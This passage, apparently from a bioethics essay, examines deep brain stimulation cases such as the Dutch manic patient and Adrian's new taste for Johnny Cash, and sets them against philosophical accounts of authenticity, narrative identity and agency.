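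The two versions are compatible. If the margin shrank over time, as in the later version, the man probably had some experience of both states before choosing between them. The later version also suggests that "on" and "off", the terms most commentators use, are shorthand for stronger and weaker stimulation. Other retellings differ more from the 2004 abstract. Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, write that his decision-making collapsed when the stimulator was activated and that he decided to spend his life in the psychiatric hospital. The abstract dates his admission to three years after stimulation began and does not describe the decision as one for life.

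### Who judged which state

The 2004 abstract records what the man chose but not why, though two commentators have suggested reasons. Glannon (2009), in *Stimulating brains, altering minds*, thinks he compared two bad conditions and found immobility worse than mania. Kraemer (2013), in *Authenticity or autonomy?*, suggests he may have felt authentic under stimulation and alienated without it. The table separates their suggestions from the facts in the abstract.

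| Who judges | Stimulation on: manic, mobile | Stimulation off: lucid, bedridden |
|---|---|---|
| The man, off | 2004 abstract: he chose this state. Glannon: it was the lesser of two evils. | 2004 abstract: he turned this state down. Glannon: it was the greater harm. Kraemer: he may have found it alienating. |
| The man, on | 2004 abstract: no view. Kraemer: he may have felt authentic. | 2004 abstract: no view. |
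| His doctors | 2004 abstract: manic, without capacity, moving acceptably. | 2004 abstract: normal mood, capacity to decide, severe disability. |
| His family | 2004 abstract: no view. | 2004 abstract: no view. |

Nobody quotes anything the man said about his condition while he was manic. If he had a family, they may have had to deal with his debts and would have visited him in one institution or the other, but the later discussions by Glannon and by Meier and D'Sa also leave out their opinion.

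### The choice he made while lucid

The simplest defence of the doctors' approach is that the man had capacity in only one of the two states, so he could make a valid decision only in that state. Meier and D'Sa call this a threshold effect, in which a treatment moves a patient above or below the threshold for capacity. They distinguish it from a supra-threshold effect, in which the patient has capacity in both states but chooses differently in each. They recommend that when a patient with a stimulator seems to lack capacity, doctors try the opposite device state before they stop seeking the patient's own decision. The Dutch doctors had in effect done this two decades earlier.

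On this defence, the Dutch man's choice had authority because he had capacity when he made it. Turning the stimulator off mattered only because it restored that capacity, and the defence does not assume that the unstimulated man was the real one. Meier and D'Sa point out that a stimulator can become part of who someone is over time, so a patient's authentic preferences may be the ones he expresses with it on. They also imagine a patient, Margaret, whose epilepsy responds to stimulation and who can weigh a complex decision only when the device is working. By the same rule, doctors should listen to her with the stimulator on.

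Glannon agrees that the choice was autonomous but finds it odd, because in making it the man gave up his ability to make further decisions, including whether to continue the treatment. Glannon compares this to an advance directive, such as one in which a person with early dementia sets out how doctors should treat her later. But dementia removes capacity gradually and permanently, whereas the man lost his as soon as the current returned, and his doctors could restore it by switching the current off. He also chose stimulation because he wanted to be able to move, and accepted the mania as a side effect, while someone who signs a self-binding directive intends to limit their own later choices.

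If mania turned him into someone else, one might still ask who benefited. Glannon concedes that it probably disrupted his narrative identity, but thinks he could still remember being unable to move and feel the relief of moving again. That seems enough for the benefit to be his. Glannon's further claim that the man's experiential interests (in how his life felt) outweighed his critical interests (in his wider values and commitments) is harder to accept. Getting out of bed and dressing himself may have been one of those commitments, and the abstract gives no reason to classify his motives as either experiential or critical.

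### Whether disability distorted the choice

One objection is that a man who cannot leave his bed might agree to almost anything that would let him stand up. Glannon replies that there is no obvious sign the patient's mood was disturbed when he decided, and that desperation does not make a decision irrational or uninformed. Berghmans (2008), in *Informed consent and decision-making capacity in neuromodulation*, is less confident about such patients in general and calls full decision-making capacity in this field an illusion. Berghmans concludes that doctors should help patients decide as carefully as the circumstances allow, not that they should stop asking for consent.

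No better circumstances were available to this man, and his disability was one of the two things he had to compare, so knowing it at first hand was an advantage. But he knew the mania only from memory. He may have remembered the elation too fondly, although the debts and the hospital admission could have reminded him of the harm. A good assessor would have asked him to describe an ordinary manic day and its consequences. The return of his insight suggests that he could have answered, and on that evidence distortion is possible but unproven.

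Someone else in his position could reasonably have chosen the nursing home. Glannon contrasts him with Sigmund Freud, who had painful mouth cancer for years but refused anything stronger than aspirin until the very end, because he would rather think in torment than not think clearly. Doctors therefore can't use the Dutch case to predict what another patient will want or how often the dilemma will arise. It is probably rare, since adjusting the stimulator usually relieves such elation. But the case does show that a person's decision-making capacity can depend on a stimulator setting, and that doctors may find him capable of choosing to lose that capacity. Leentjens and his colleagues noted in 2004 that work on the ethics of competence had not addressed this possibility.

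### Autonomy against authenticity

Kraemer's suggestion draws on her earlier paper, *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011), where she treats authenticity and alienation as feelings, which patients express by saying that they feel like themselves or no longer do. Rereading the Schüpbach interviews, she argues that some patients feel alienated by stimulation, while others feel that it has ended an alienation their illness caused.

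On Kraemer's reading, the Dutch man may have belonged to the second group. She uses "autonomous" to mean mentally competent, so in her terms he was not autonomous under stimulation. If he also felt like himself only under stimulation, no stimulator setting could have made him both autonomous and authentic.

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this is speculation, because a claim about how authentic the man felt would need his own testimony. Richter is right that the testimony is missing, although Kraemer called her idea only "at least a possibility". (Earlier in the paper, Richter says, inconsistently, that Kraemer's conclusions rest on the testimony of one patient.) The same objection applies to Glannon's account of the man's motives. He may have chosen the ward to escape the suffering of immobility, as Glannon supposes, but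 he may also have dreaded nursing homes or missed the elation. Glannon's main claim survives, because whether the man was competent to choose, and in that sense autonomous, depends on the doctors' assessment and not on guesses about his reasons.

The man's own testimony would have been useful, especially his recollections when lucid. If he had said while manic that he had never felt more like himself, the stimulation could have induced that approval. Meier and D'Sa propose a procedure that could have captured both kinds of testimony. Doctors ask the patient for his decision and his reasons in one device state, write the reasons down word for word, and ask again in the other state before showing him what he said earlier. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert hold that the ethical question about such changes is whether patients find them disruptive or liberating, but they do not report which this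 patient found them.

If Kraemer guessed correctly that the man felt authentic under stimulation, the doctors should still have done what they did, because he chose that state while he had capacity. Respect for his competent decision and respect for his feelings both supported keeping him stimulated on the ward. They would have conflicted if he had chosen the nursing home when lucid and then, at the higher setting, protested that his doctors were about to take away his real self. The ordinary rule about capacity would then favour the nursing home, and it is hard to see how a feeling that arose during mania could outweigh it.

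*Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014), a reply to Kraemer, rejects her contrast. It argues that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity, so doctors who check only for competence have not yet fully respected a patient's autonomy. This may well be the better use of the word "autonomy", but it makes the doctors' task harder, because they could assess the man's capacity but had no agreed test of his authenticity.

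### What would have changed the verdict

After a month on the ward the man, still manic, might beg the staff to switch the stimulator off. He lacks capacity, so his request is not a valid refusal, but the staff can easily find out whether he would stand by it by switching off the current, waiting until he is lucid and asking him. If he then wants the nursing home, that decision replaces the old one. If he asks for the current back and then begs again the next day, his lucid choice still takes priority under the capacity rule. But his distress under treatment would be a new fact that he should have to consider before asking for the current again, and at some point his doctors could fairly decline to go on.

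The problem changes if he keeps his capacity under stimulation and the two competent choices conflict. Meier and D'Sa list five ways to proceed:

- Doctors could follow the choice he makes in his usual device state, which after three years of treatment would mean with the stimulator on.
- They could follow his latest choice, as medicine generally does, though the answer would then depend on when they last adjusted the device.
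- They could follow his earliest choice, but this would require a change in the law, because a competent patient can normally revise a decision.
- They could confront him in each state with the reasons he gave in the other. He might reach agreement with himself, but if he didn't, there would be no neutral state in which he could judge between the two.
- They could redesign the options until he picked the same one in both states.

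Meier and D'Sa do not say which option is best, because that depends on how one understands authenticity. The last option looks most attractive for this man, if someone could have arranged a third place for him to live.

Harm to other people could also have changed the verdict, because his consent covered only risks to himself. Staff on a psychiatric ward could presumably stop him from running up more debts, but if he had attacked other patients and the staff could not prevent it, the doctors would have had good reason to turn the current down despite his choice. Richter doubts that unpleasant behaviour alone would justify forcing a patient to give up the device, even if stimulation changes his personality so that he treats everyone badly and feels authentic doing so. That hypothetical patient isn't manic, however, and for mania that no treatment controls, Richter thinks instructions written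 in advance could help.

A new treatment would have been the best reason to ask the man again. He had preferred movement to lucidity when he couldn't have both, but he might have accepted a treatment that offered both. Glannon thinks the doctors had a duty to offer him a later review, with the stimulation stopped so that he could decide with a clear mind, and that they would have had to respect a competent refusal of that offer. Respecting a refusal is reasonable for routine reviews, since each one would return him to the condition he had chosen to escape. It is less convincing if a better drug or electrode has appeared since he refused, because he would have refused without knowing about it. To tell him, the doctors would have to switch off the stimulation and wait, perhaps for a few hours, until he could follow the explanation from his bed.

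## When is a changed desire one's own?

Several philosophical theories might have helped the Dutch man's doctors judge whether a wish he formed under stimulation was really his, and a clinician could turn each theory into questions for a patient. Adrian, from the Dutch OCD interviews, is a good case to apply them to because his doctors also published a detailed account of his taste in music.

### Adrian and Johnny Cash

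*A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Adrian, who was 59 and had lived with OCD for 46 years when he came to the clinic. Within six months of starting stimulation, with behavioural therapy added during that time, his score on the standard OCD scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and assertive and began to call himself "Adrian-2".

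Music had never mattered much to the patient. For decades he had listened to the Beatles, some Dutch songs and especially the Rolling Stones. His mood and manner changed within minutes of the first stimulation, but his taste in music didn't change until about half a year after surgery. He heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else. He paced the room to the songs, feeling like the hero of a film. Whenever the stimulator ran down or went off by accident, he returned to his old favourites and ignored Cash without realising it.

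Mantione and colleagues concluded that the patient had not swapped one obsession for another, because he enjoyed listening to Johnny Cash, didn't do it out of anxiety, and felt no discomfort when he couldn't. They suggested that the current may have changed how his reward system responds to rhythm and tone of voice. Alternatively, stimulation may have made him confident, and Cash's songs suited how he now saw himself.

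According to the case report, the return of his old taste when the current was off suggests that the current affected his taste directly. But his relief from OCD also depended on the current, so switching it off can't show whether the current changed his taste directly or by relieving his OCD. The report covers only one man and describes no blinded test. Under some theories of authenticity, whether the new taste was his own depends on which explanation is right.

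### A self to discover

Essentialists hold that each person has a true self of deep, stable characteristics, and that a desire is authentic if it fits them. *Authenticity and Historicity* (Lucas, 2014) attributes a "true self" account of this kind to the philosopher Charles Taylor. A clinician who accepted it would ask what the patient was like before the illness, and whether people who knew the patient at that time see the change as in character.

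Nine of the 18 patients whom de Haan and colleagues interviewed compared themselves with who they had been before OCD. One man was glad when his older sister said she could see the cheerful, mischievous boy again. Adrian noticed that he was doing things his father used to do, and took this as a sign that his new behaviour was in his genes.

The test gives no clear answer about whether Adrian's liking for Johnny Cash is his own. His old taste for the Rolling Stones had been fixed for decades and came back whenever the current stopped, which suggests that taste is really his. But he developed OCD at 13, in about 1960, and the Rolling Stones formed in 1962, so his old taste also arose during the illness, and nobody knows what he would have liked without OCD.

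Many philosophers doubt that there is a fixed self to find. Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu adopt a reply from Neil Levy, who points out that people have talents and dispositions that suit them to some activities better than others, even if these can change. Essentialists can also accept radical change. On one reading of *A Christmas Carol*, the ghosts help Scrooge discover that he was never a miser at heart. Levy's version is easier to believe but harder to apply, because if dispositions can change, a clinician who sees one that seems new can't easily tell whether it was there all along.

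### A self to create

Existentialists hold that people make themselves who they are by choosing, and in the strongest version of this view, no fixed nature limits the choice. A clinician who took this view would ask whether the patient has chosen to be like this. Adrian did not choose to be moved by a song on the radio, but he did choose to buy the records and make the songs part of his life. On this view, the way he lives with his passion therefore has a better claim to be authentic than the passion itself.

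A choice has to start from something, because someone with no given preferences would have no reason to pick one character over another. Nyholm and O'Neill (2017) respond to this difficulty in *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value: Further Reflections* by combining ideas from two existentialists. Jean-Paul Sartre called it "bad faith" to believe that one has a fixed essence and can do nothing about it. Simone de Beauvoir thought that human life is partly given and partly free, and that an honest person accepts both.

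Nyholm and O'Neill add that technologies such as DBS now let patients change things about themselves that they once had to accept. This makes self-creation more plausible, but it gives patients no basis for deciding which of their given characteristics to keep.

### Endorsement and its history

Harry Frankfurt holds that a desire is a person's own if she endorses it wholeheartedly, meaning that she wants to have it and is not divided about it. By this standard, an addict's craving for a drug is not his own if he wishes he did not have it. Adrian's passion for Cash is his own, since nothing he told his doctors suggests that he would rather be without it.

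Endorsement may be too easy a test to pass, because if stimulation can change what a patient enjoys, it might also change what he endorses. De Haan and colleagues compare this to alcohol, since people are unlikely to see being drunk as a problem while they are drunk. Frankfurt answered that everyone's character has causes outside their control, so what matters is which desires a person endorses now, however she came to endorse them. This position is consistent, but it gives clinicians no way to distinguish a conviction from induced approval.

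The philosopher David DeGrazia asks for more. He holds that a project of self-creation is authentic if it is both honest and autonomous. As Pugh and colleagues set out his view, it is autonomous if it meets three conditions:

1. The person chooses the project because she prefers it.
2. She has this preference because she identifies with it and prefers to have it, or at least is disposed to.
3. Her identification with it does not result mainly from influences that she would find alienating if she reflected carefully.

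Adrian seems to meet the first two conditions, and he is open about how much he has changed. To check the third, a clinician would explain how the stimulation might have produced his taste for Johnny Cash and ask whether that bothers him. He had apparently made the connection himself, since he told his doctors that "it seems as if Johnny Cash goes together with DBS", and he kept listening to the music.

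But Adrian reflects on this with the stimulator on, and the current may be affecting his reflection too. A clinician could ask him again with the stimulator off. By then, however, his OCD would probably have returned, and his compulsions would also keep him from judging neutrally.

DeGrazia's third condition concerns how a desire came about, and some philosophers give this history a larger role. John Christman argues that a desire is autonomous only if the person would not feel alienated from it after reflecting, without distortion, on how it developed. Alfred Mele goes further, arguing that some histories prevent a value from being autonomous even if the person is entirely happy with it.

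Mele imagines two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann loves working twelve hours a day, while Beth has many other interests and has thought carefully about them. Their dean secretly hires brainwashers to give Beth the same values as Ann. Beth now loves the long days and endorses them as wholeheartedly as Ann does. Mele concludes that Ann is autonomous in this respect and Beth is not, because the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to assess and revise her own values.

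A clinician who follows Mele would ask whether the change came about through the patient's own judgment or bypassed it. If the stimulation made Cash's voice rewarding, it bypassed Adrian's judgment. But people rarely reason their way to a favourite singer, and nobody was trying to manipulate Adrian. Mele also makes an exception for changes that people arrange for themselves, and Adrian had agreed to the operation. He agreed to it to relieve his OCD, though, so the exception covers his new taste only partly, if at all.

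The obvious problem for historical accounts is that genes and upbringing shape people without their consent, as OCD did to Adrian when he was 13. If every such influence disqualified a desire, hardly any desires would count as a person's own. Mele can answer that ordinary influences usually leave people able to reconsider what they have absorbed, whereas Beth can't shed her new values. A clinician could at least check whether Adrian can reconsider his desire for music, for example by finding out whether he can still tire of a song or skip the music when his wife has guests.

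### When the patient doubts her own judgment

*Mental Disorder and the Concept of Authenticity* (Erler and Hope, 2014) draws on personal accounts and studies of people with mental disorders, mostly bipolar disorder and anorexia nervosa. Many of these people worried about which parts of themselves were authentic. Some regarded only their healthy self as authentic, while others saw the disorder as part of who they were or felt that they had two equally authentic selves. Some thought that whatever came from medication was not authentic. Others considered authenticity irrelevant and cared only about which life was better.

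Erler and Hope object that Frankfurt and DeGrazia have little to offer such people. Suppose a woman with bipolar disorder wants to leave her job whenever her mood is high and keep it whenever her mood is level, and she asks her psychiatrist which wish is really hers. Telling her that it is the one she endorses wholeheartedly or after careful reflection won't help, because she endorses each in turn and wants to know which endorsement to trust. Erler and Hope argue that someone in her position needs to work out what is authentic before deciding what to endorse.

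Adrian doesn't have this problem, because he is sure of himself. He would have it if his wife made him wonder whether Adrian-2 was an improvement, since Adrian-2 would be the one considering the question.

Defenders of Frankfurt and DeGrazia could reply that the two philosophers set out to define authenticity, and that a correct definition need not be useful as advice. That seems a fair defence of their theories, but the psychiatrist still has nothing to tell the woman.

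### Values that cohere and last

Pugh and colleagues identify the true self with whichever of a person's values and rational beliefs fit together. They follow the philosopher Laura Waddell Ekstrom, who argues that such values tend to last because reasons support them, and that the person can defend them against challenges and feels comfortable owning them. On this account, the true self doesn't need a hidden core. Pugh and colleagues compare this to the view in the theory of knowledge that beliefs can justify one another without resting on a foundation.

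On their account, a person's current values must fit together, and if they have changed, she must also be able to make sense of the change in terms of something she already valued and still does. They read the story of Scrooge differently from the essentialist. The ghosts show him that he will die alone and despised, and this persuades him to change only because he already thinks such a life would be bad. A person may eventually replace all her values, but only in stages, like sailors who rebuild a raft at sea and need some of the planks to stand on.

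A clinician would therefore ask the patient why she wants something, what else she cares about, and how long she has cared about it. In earlier work, Pugh and colleagues suggested that patients should reflect on their changes with stimulation both on and off. The woman with bipolar disorder might remember that she has complained about her job for years, including when she was well, which would support her wish to leave. If her only reason is that she expects to be famous by the summer, the wish has much less support.

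Adrian's taste for Johnny Cash is harder to classify. He agreed to surgery because he wanted to be free of anxiety. If he came to like Cash because the music suited his new confidence, he can make sense of the change. Pugh and colleagues allow that a patient's reasons for consenting to treatment can make its results intelligible to her, even if she doesn't understand how the stimulation produced them. If the stimulation simply made Cash's voice rewarding, Adrian's earlier values explain much less of his taste. The taste could still become part of him, because it doesn't conflict with anything else he cares about.

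Pugh and colleagues admit that their account is hard to apply to a patient who has two coherent but opposing sets of values. She has no third set to help her choose between them. Other people can point out reasons she may have missed, but in the end she has to decide which self to put first.

Nyholm and O'Neill think authenticity can be judged at a single moment, and they doubt that a person's history needs to be considered. Someone who has had severe OCD for decades would stay closer to her past by keeping her compulsions, but her true self might be better served by losing them. Pugh and colleagues can accept this example, because on their account a person can reject a large part of her past. Nyholm and O'Neill reply that only coherence then matters to the judgment. The patient can look at the values she has now and see which option fits them, however old or new they are.

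Nyholm and O'Neill are probably right about a single doubtful desire in someone whose other values are stable. Their view is less convincing when a treatment may have changed many values at once. Joan's contempt for thrift, her plan to travel and her wish to sing in bars fit together very well, so a clinician who checked only her present values would find nothing wrong. If the clinician also considered her past, the result would depend on whether something she cared about before the operation explains her new values, as an old love of singing might. At one point Nyholm and O'Neill do write of a feature cohering with a person's "earlier positions", which makes the person's history relevant after all.

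### Why the tests disagree

Pugh distinguishes between theories based on how a change came about and theories based on what changed. DeGrazia and Mele focus on how it came about, though DeGrazia also requires the person's endorsement. Essentialists ask whether what changed fits the person's underlying self, and the coherence account covers both how the change came about and what changed. For Frankfurt, only the person's present attitude matters. The theorists can therefore agree on every fact about Adrian and still disagree about whether his passion for Cash is his own.

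More evidence would settle only some of these disagreements. Suppose Adrian's doctors varied the current without telling him, and his taste changed while his confidence and OCD stayed the same. This would suggest that the current acts directly on his taste. That would count against the taste being his own on Mele's account and weaken the case for it on the coherence account, but it would make no difference on Frankfurt's. The essentialist would need to know what Adrian would have liked if he had never been ill, which no experiment could show.

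"Janet", from the same interviews, disliked caring less about other people but believed this was her real self. Frankfurt's test would count the change as foreign to her, while an essentialist who trusted her account would count it as her own.

Whether a changed desire is one's own hardly matters for a record collection. James Hughes, whom Pugh and colleagues quote on medication for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, says what matters is whether the drug makes people happier and better able to achieve their goals. Adrian's new taste in music is a success by that standard. Pugh and colleagues wonder how much achieving a goal adds to a person's life if the goal doesn't express her character. This worry is more serious for the sale of Joan's house than for Adrian's Johnny Cash CDs.

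### Whose values people find in the true self

For patients who switch between two states of mind, Nyholm and O'Neill propose a further test. The patient and her family should ask whether her values in each state are "tolerable values", which other people can regard as sensible or legitimate even if they don't share them. If only one state passes, Nyholm and O'Neill think there is reason to see it as closer to her true self, because shared values help to sustain her relationships. They apply the test only to patients whose own values are too unstable to settle the matter. Even then, they don't think the result always justifies steering her towards that state, and they warn families against using their shared values to dictate how she should live.

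Their argument doesn't support their conclusion very well. If one state of mind makes family life easier, that is a reason to hope the patient stays in it, but not evidence that she is more herself in it. Pugh and colleagues object that people value authenticity because they want their lives to be their own, which makes other people's values an odd way to measure it. They also fear that this measure would allow paternalism "via the back door", with doctors presenting their own view of what is good for a patient as what she really wants.

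Psychologists have found that people readily make this kind of mistake. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked participants to imagine a stranger who had changed, such as a bad father who became a good one, or the reverse. Participants said whether the change came from his true self or from his "surface self", meaning the things he had learned from society or other people. They were more likely to attribute changes for the better to the true self. In a second study, participants' own moral values influenced what they judged to be part of a person's true self.

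Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both studies with 803 Americans and found the same pattern. On average, participants attributed 2.7 of four good changes and 2.1 of four bad ones to the true self. In the political studies, participants rated on a nine-point scale how far the person's true self had emerged after changes such as a sexist coming to believe in equality or an atheist becoming religious.

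| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| Conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

These are tendencies, and participants still attributed about half of the bad changes to the true self. Some of the changes are also poor tests of political values. Lee and Feldman, like the original team, counted a greedy person becoming generous as a change in a liberal direction, although most conservatives would presumably approve of it too. Participants were judging strangers from a few lines of text, which is very different from judging a husband after decades of marriage. The experiments can't show whether a true self exists or, if it does, whether it is good.

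Something similar seems to happen in clinics, though. One woman in the Dutch interviews judged whether a change was her own by how pleased she was with it. Acevedo and colleagues, who saw the self re-emerging in their patients, reject the term "personality changes" as misleading. Adrian and his wife disagreed about whether he had become more himself. Either of them may have been right, but each was also saying what they wanted to be true. Janet is an exception, because she recognised herself in a change she disliked.

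Clinicians can reduce the risk by asking relatives separately what they don't recognise in the patient and what they don't like. They should be equally careful about their own reasons. If Joan's neurologist thinks selling the house would be bad for her, he should tell her so rather than question whether the wish is her own, because she can argue with him about the money but has no way to prove that she is the real Joan.

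## Narrative and relational accounts of identity

Joan can tell the neurologist how a thrifty parish bookkeeper came to want a year of singing in bars, even though she cannot prove that she is the real Joan. The philosopher Marya Schechtman argues that being able to tell such a story matters more than matching a hidden core, because people make themselves who they are by living their lives as stories. Much of the writing on DBS and identity starts from her work. Other philosophers disagree with her about who gets to tell the story, and some doubt that a patient's story can settle anything when the family tells a different one.

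### A life that makes sense as a story

Schechtman holds that an action, trait or belief belongs to a person because it has a place in the story they live by. This story need not be written down, but it has to meet two constraints. Under the articulation constraint, the person should be able to give the main facts of their life and explain why they acted as they did and how it all fits together. Under the reality constraint, the story has to fit basic observable facts, so a man does not become Wellington by seeming to remember winning the battle of Waterloo.

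On this view people can change radically and keep their identity as long as their story continues, but a break in it threatens their identity. *Deep Brain Stimulation and the Search for Identity* (Witt, Kuhn and colleagues, 2011) discusses a 38-year-old journalist from the Schüpbach interviews who had lived with Parkinson's disease for thirty years. She said that fighting it had given her life meaning. Stimulation reduced her motor handicap by 75%, but eighteen months later she had stopped working, her family no longer interested her and she felt like a machine. *Deep Brain Stimulation Through the "Lens of Agency"* (Goddard) explains Schechtman's view that such patients have lost the projects and self-understandings around which they had organised their lives, sometimes including the illness itself, and don't know how to go on.

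Schechtman treats sudden changes separately. *What we (Should) Talk about when we Talk about Deep Brain Stimulation* recounts that she drew on press reports of people whose depression lifted almost at once when doctors switched on the current, sometimes during the operation. Because such a change is abrupt, affects everything the patient experiences, and can plausibly be explained only by the current, it can seem to end the story of a depressed person and begin that of a happy one. She doesn't think slower troubles like the journalist's have a single, simple cause.

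She also suggests remedies, which de Haan and colleagues summarise. Patients shaken by a sudden change can take a longer view and remember that they chose the treatment, which makes the change part of something they did. For slower changes, clinicians can help patients and relatives work out before the operation how their lives might continue after it.

Schechtman's invented patient Mr. Garrison is harder to help. He is a shy 61-year-old Republican devoted to his job. After DBS for tremor and severe apathy, he is gregarious, votes Democrat and has given up work to campaign for good causes. If he says that he developed these passions naturally, he breaks the reality constraint, because the stimulation produced them. If he admits this, Schechtman thinks he breaks the articulation constraint, because he can't explain how his actions flow from his own plans and beliefs.

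However, Mr. Garrison seems able to fit the change into his life story. He could say that he agreed to an operation for his tremor, that it changed what he cared about, and that he has been busy with his causes ever since. This account is true and easy to follow. The philosopher Françoise Baylis makes essentially this argument against Schechtman.

Jecker and Ko, in *Is That the Same Person?*, argue that narrative identity persists by degrees, so Mr. Garrison's family would not have to decide whether he is the same man or a new one. Leuenberger (2021), in *Losing Meaning*, compares DBS with Prozac, Ritalin, psychedelics and psychotherapy. She finds that the effect on a person's story depends on how fast the change happens, how clearly the patient can see its cause, how far the patient takes part in it, and whether an intense experience accompanies it. A voltage change in DBS can lift a patient's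 mood within minutes without the patient's participation, whereas psychotherapy usually works slowly and requires the patient to take part.

### Other people as co-authors

Baylis accepts that identity is a story but denies that anyone writes it alone. A person gives an account of herself, and other people accept it, resist it or offer their own version. Her identity is whatever story can, for the time being, balance how she sees herself with how they see her, a balance Baylis calls equilibrium. If other people reject the story, the person can revise it, look for people who will accept it, or decide that the others are wrong.

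The body affects these negotiations too. In a memoir, the German academic Helmut Dubiel described having to choose between talking and walking after DBS for Parkinson's disease. At low amplitude he spoke clearly but could hardly move and became depressed, while at high amplitude he could walk but people could barely hear him. A professor whose students can't hear him will struggle to remain a professor in their eyes, however he sees himself.

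Baylis argues that DBS is not in itself a threat to identity, because nobody has a preset life story for it to disrupt. If DBS were a threat because it changes which stories a patient can tell about herself, then marriage, promotion and Parkinson's disease would be threats too. She thinks the attitudes of other people often do more damage, because a patient whom everyone treats as an invalid has few other roles open to her.

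She makes an exception for agency, by which she means the ability to make informed and rational choices. Her example is a patient who gambles compulsively after DBS because of direct manipulation of the brain rather than the patient's own intentions or beliefs. (Dopamine drugs may be a more likely cause of such gambling, but the argument would apply to them too.) In her view, a patient who loses enough agency can no longer contribute to the story of her own life, which puts her identity in danger as well.

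### Core attitudes and patterns

Witt and colleagues object that narrative theories face the same difficulty as existentialism, which is that a choice has to start from something. They allow that a defender could reply that other people tell a child's story before the child can, which would be close to Baylis's view.

They prefer to divide a person's attitudes into a core, on which many other attitudes rest, and a periphery. Someone who loses a firm belief in God may have to reconsider much of her life, while changing her mind about whether it is windy outside affects hardly anything else. On this model, a person changes if and only if her core attitudes change, regardless of whether those attitudes came from reflection, upbringing or an electrode. The journalist would count as changed if her ambition and her interest in other people had rested on her fight against the disease.

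According to Witt and colleagues, Big Five questionnaires probably can't detect such a change because they don't measure which attitudes depend on which. A patient's scores might barely change even if she lost the belief her life was organized around.

Roy Dings and Leon de Bruin adapted the philosopher Shaun Gallagher's "pattern theory of self", which treats the self as a cluster of aspects: bodily, experiential, emotional, social, cognitive, narrative, "extended" (such as the possessions and jobs people identify with) and "situated" (in particular surroundings). No single aspect is essential. A clinician would compare the pattern before and after treatment, and any difference would count as some change in the self. Dings and de Bruin want to catch changes that a narrower theory would miss, such as when a patient tells the same life story as before but no longer feels at ease with other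 people.

### What a good story can't settle

De Haan and colleagues object that Schechtman's two constraints rule out very little. A patient who has become blunt can say "this is a side effect" or "this is who I am", and either can be part of a coherent story that fits the observable facts. People want to know whether a change really expresses who they are, and fitting it into a plausible story doesn't tell them. De Haan and colleagues also find no guidance in Schechtman's account on whose story to believe when a patient and her family disagree, or when there is reason to distrust the patient's view of herself.

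De Haan and colleagues also criticize the other accounts. Baylis worries about lost agency, they argue, but her theory gives little reason to question what a patient says about herself. Witt and colleagues don't specify how many attitudes must depend on another before it counts as core, and losing a core attitude, such as faith, can be authentic or inauthentic. De Haan and colleagues see the pattern theory as a list that doesn't explain how its items relate, and as so inclusive that almost anything counts as a change of self.

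Schechtman's defenders can answer part of this objection, because a story has to fit the facts, including what happens when a clinician changes the stimulation settings. Such tests can make one story implausible, but they can't rule out either when the bluntness and the relief come and go together.

Goddard draws another reply from Catriona Mackenzie and Jacqui Poltera's work on schizophrenia. A person can include an illness in her life story without endorsing what it made her think or do, and the same should hold for a side effect. The journalist could describe the eighteen months in which stimulation took away her passion, if that is what happened, and then go back to the clinic to have the settings changed. A narrative theory therefore doesn't require patients to accept every effect of stimulation, though it still doesn't specify which effects they should disown.

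The most promising reply, also in Goddard, is to use a separate theory of autonomy instead of expecting a theory of identity to explain both. She follows Mackenzie and Mary Walker, who treat autonomy as a set of skills for understanding, directing and evaluating oneself, together with enough self-trust and self-respect to use them. People learn these skills from others and need others' support to exercise them. DBS may weaken the skills, or it may restore them by relieving an illness. This account gives Baylis a reason to doubt some patients, because a man can tell a fluent story about himself and still be unable to stop, reconsider or take in a criticism. But it can't settle a disagreement between a patient and his wife when both have the skills.

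A simpler defence of Dings and de Bruin is that they set out to describe changes in the self and expressly made no claim about whether those changes were good for the patient. Clinicians do need more than a description, but a fuller description is still useful to them.

### Agency in the clinic

In *Staying in the Loop* (2017), Goering and colleagues consider "closed-loop" stimulators, which adjust themselves by algorithm. In psychiatry, such a device could take over at least some of the control that people normally have, or seem to have, over their moods and impulses. Drawing on reports from people who had older devices for depression or OCD, they extend to the device the idea of relational agency, the ability to act for oneself with the support of others. A friend who tells a man that he has talked enough can help him behave as he wants to. On this view, a stimulator might also help him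 if it supports his aims and he can still question what it does.

Schönau and colleagues developed an "Agency Map" that researchers can use to ask patients about their agency. The map, which Richter describes, has four dimensions, each tied to a particular ability. The questions in the last column apply it to Joan. Schönau and colleagues ask users of neural devices questions similar to the first and last of these.

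| Dimension | Ability | Question for Joan |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Intentional control over goal-directed action | When you left the parish, was that under your control? |
| Privacy | Negotiating other people's access to oneself | Who may see your settings or ask for a change? |
| Authenticity | Integrating past, present and future states of the self | How does the travelling connect with the life you had before? |
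| Trust | Interpreting sensory feedback about one's position | Do you trust yourself with the stimulator on? |

Richter thinks the map is incomplete without an account of autonomy, and warns that patients may use such words differently from researchers. He also argues that inner conflict need not be a symptom. Someone can accept the arguments against eating meat, keep eating it, and still be entirely herself. A low score for integration might therefore only show that the patient answered honestly about her conflicts.

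All these questions go to the patient, who may not know the answers. Goddard notes that some partners in the Schüpbach interviews contradicted the patients about what had changed. Adrian's wife, for instance, could tell when he was annoying strangers even when he could not. But patients know things that relatives can only guess, such as whether an urge felt resistible. Witt and colleagues therefore recommend long-term studies that combine questionnaires with interviews of both patients and caregivers. A clinician could do this on a small scale by asking the patient and the caregiver each to describe particular incidents before asking what they mean.

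### Joan and her husband

Suppose the neurologist does this and hears two stories that agree about nearly every incident. Joan's husband says she was careful until she had the operation and the stimulation made her a spendthrift. Joan says she was careful first because other people depended on her and then because she was ill, and that she wants to travel while her hands still work.

Schechtman's constraints support Joan's account at first, since her reasons are easy to follow. They would support it less if she insisted that the stimulator had played no part, and a small reduction in current then restored her thrift without bringing back the tremor. If she still wanted to go after the reduction, her husband would have to revise his own story.

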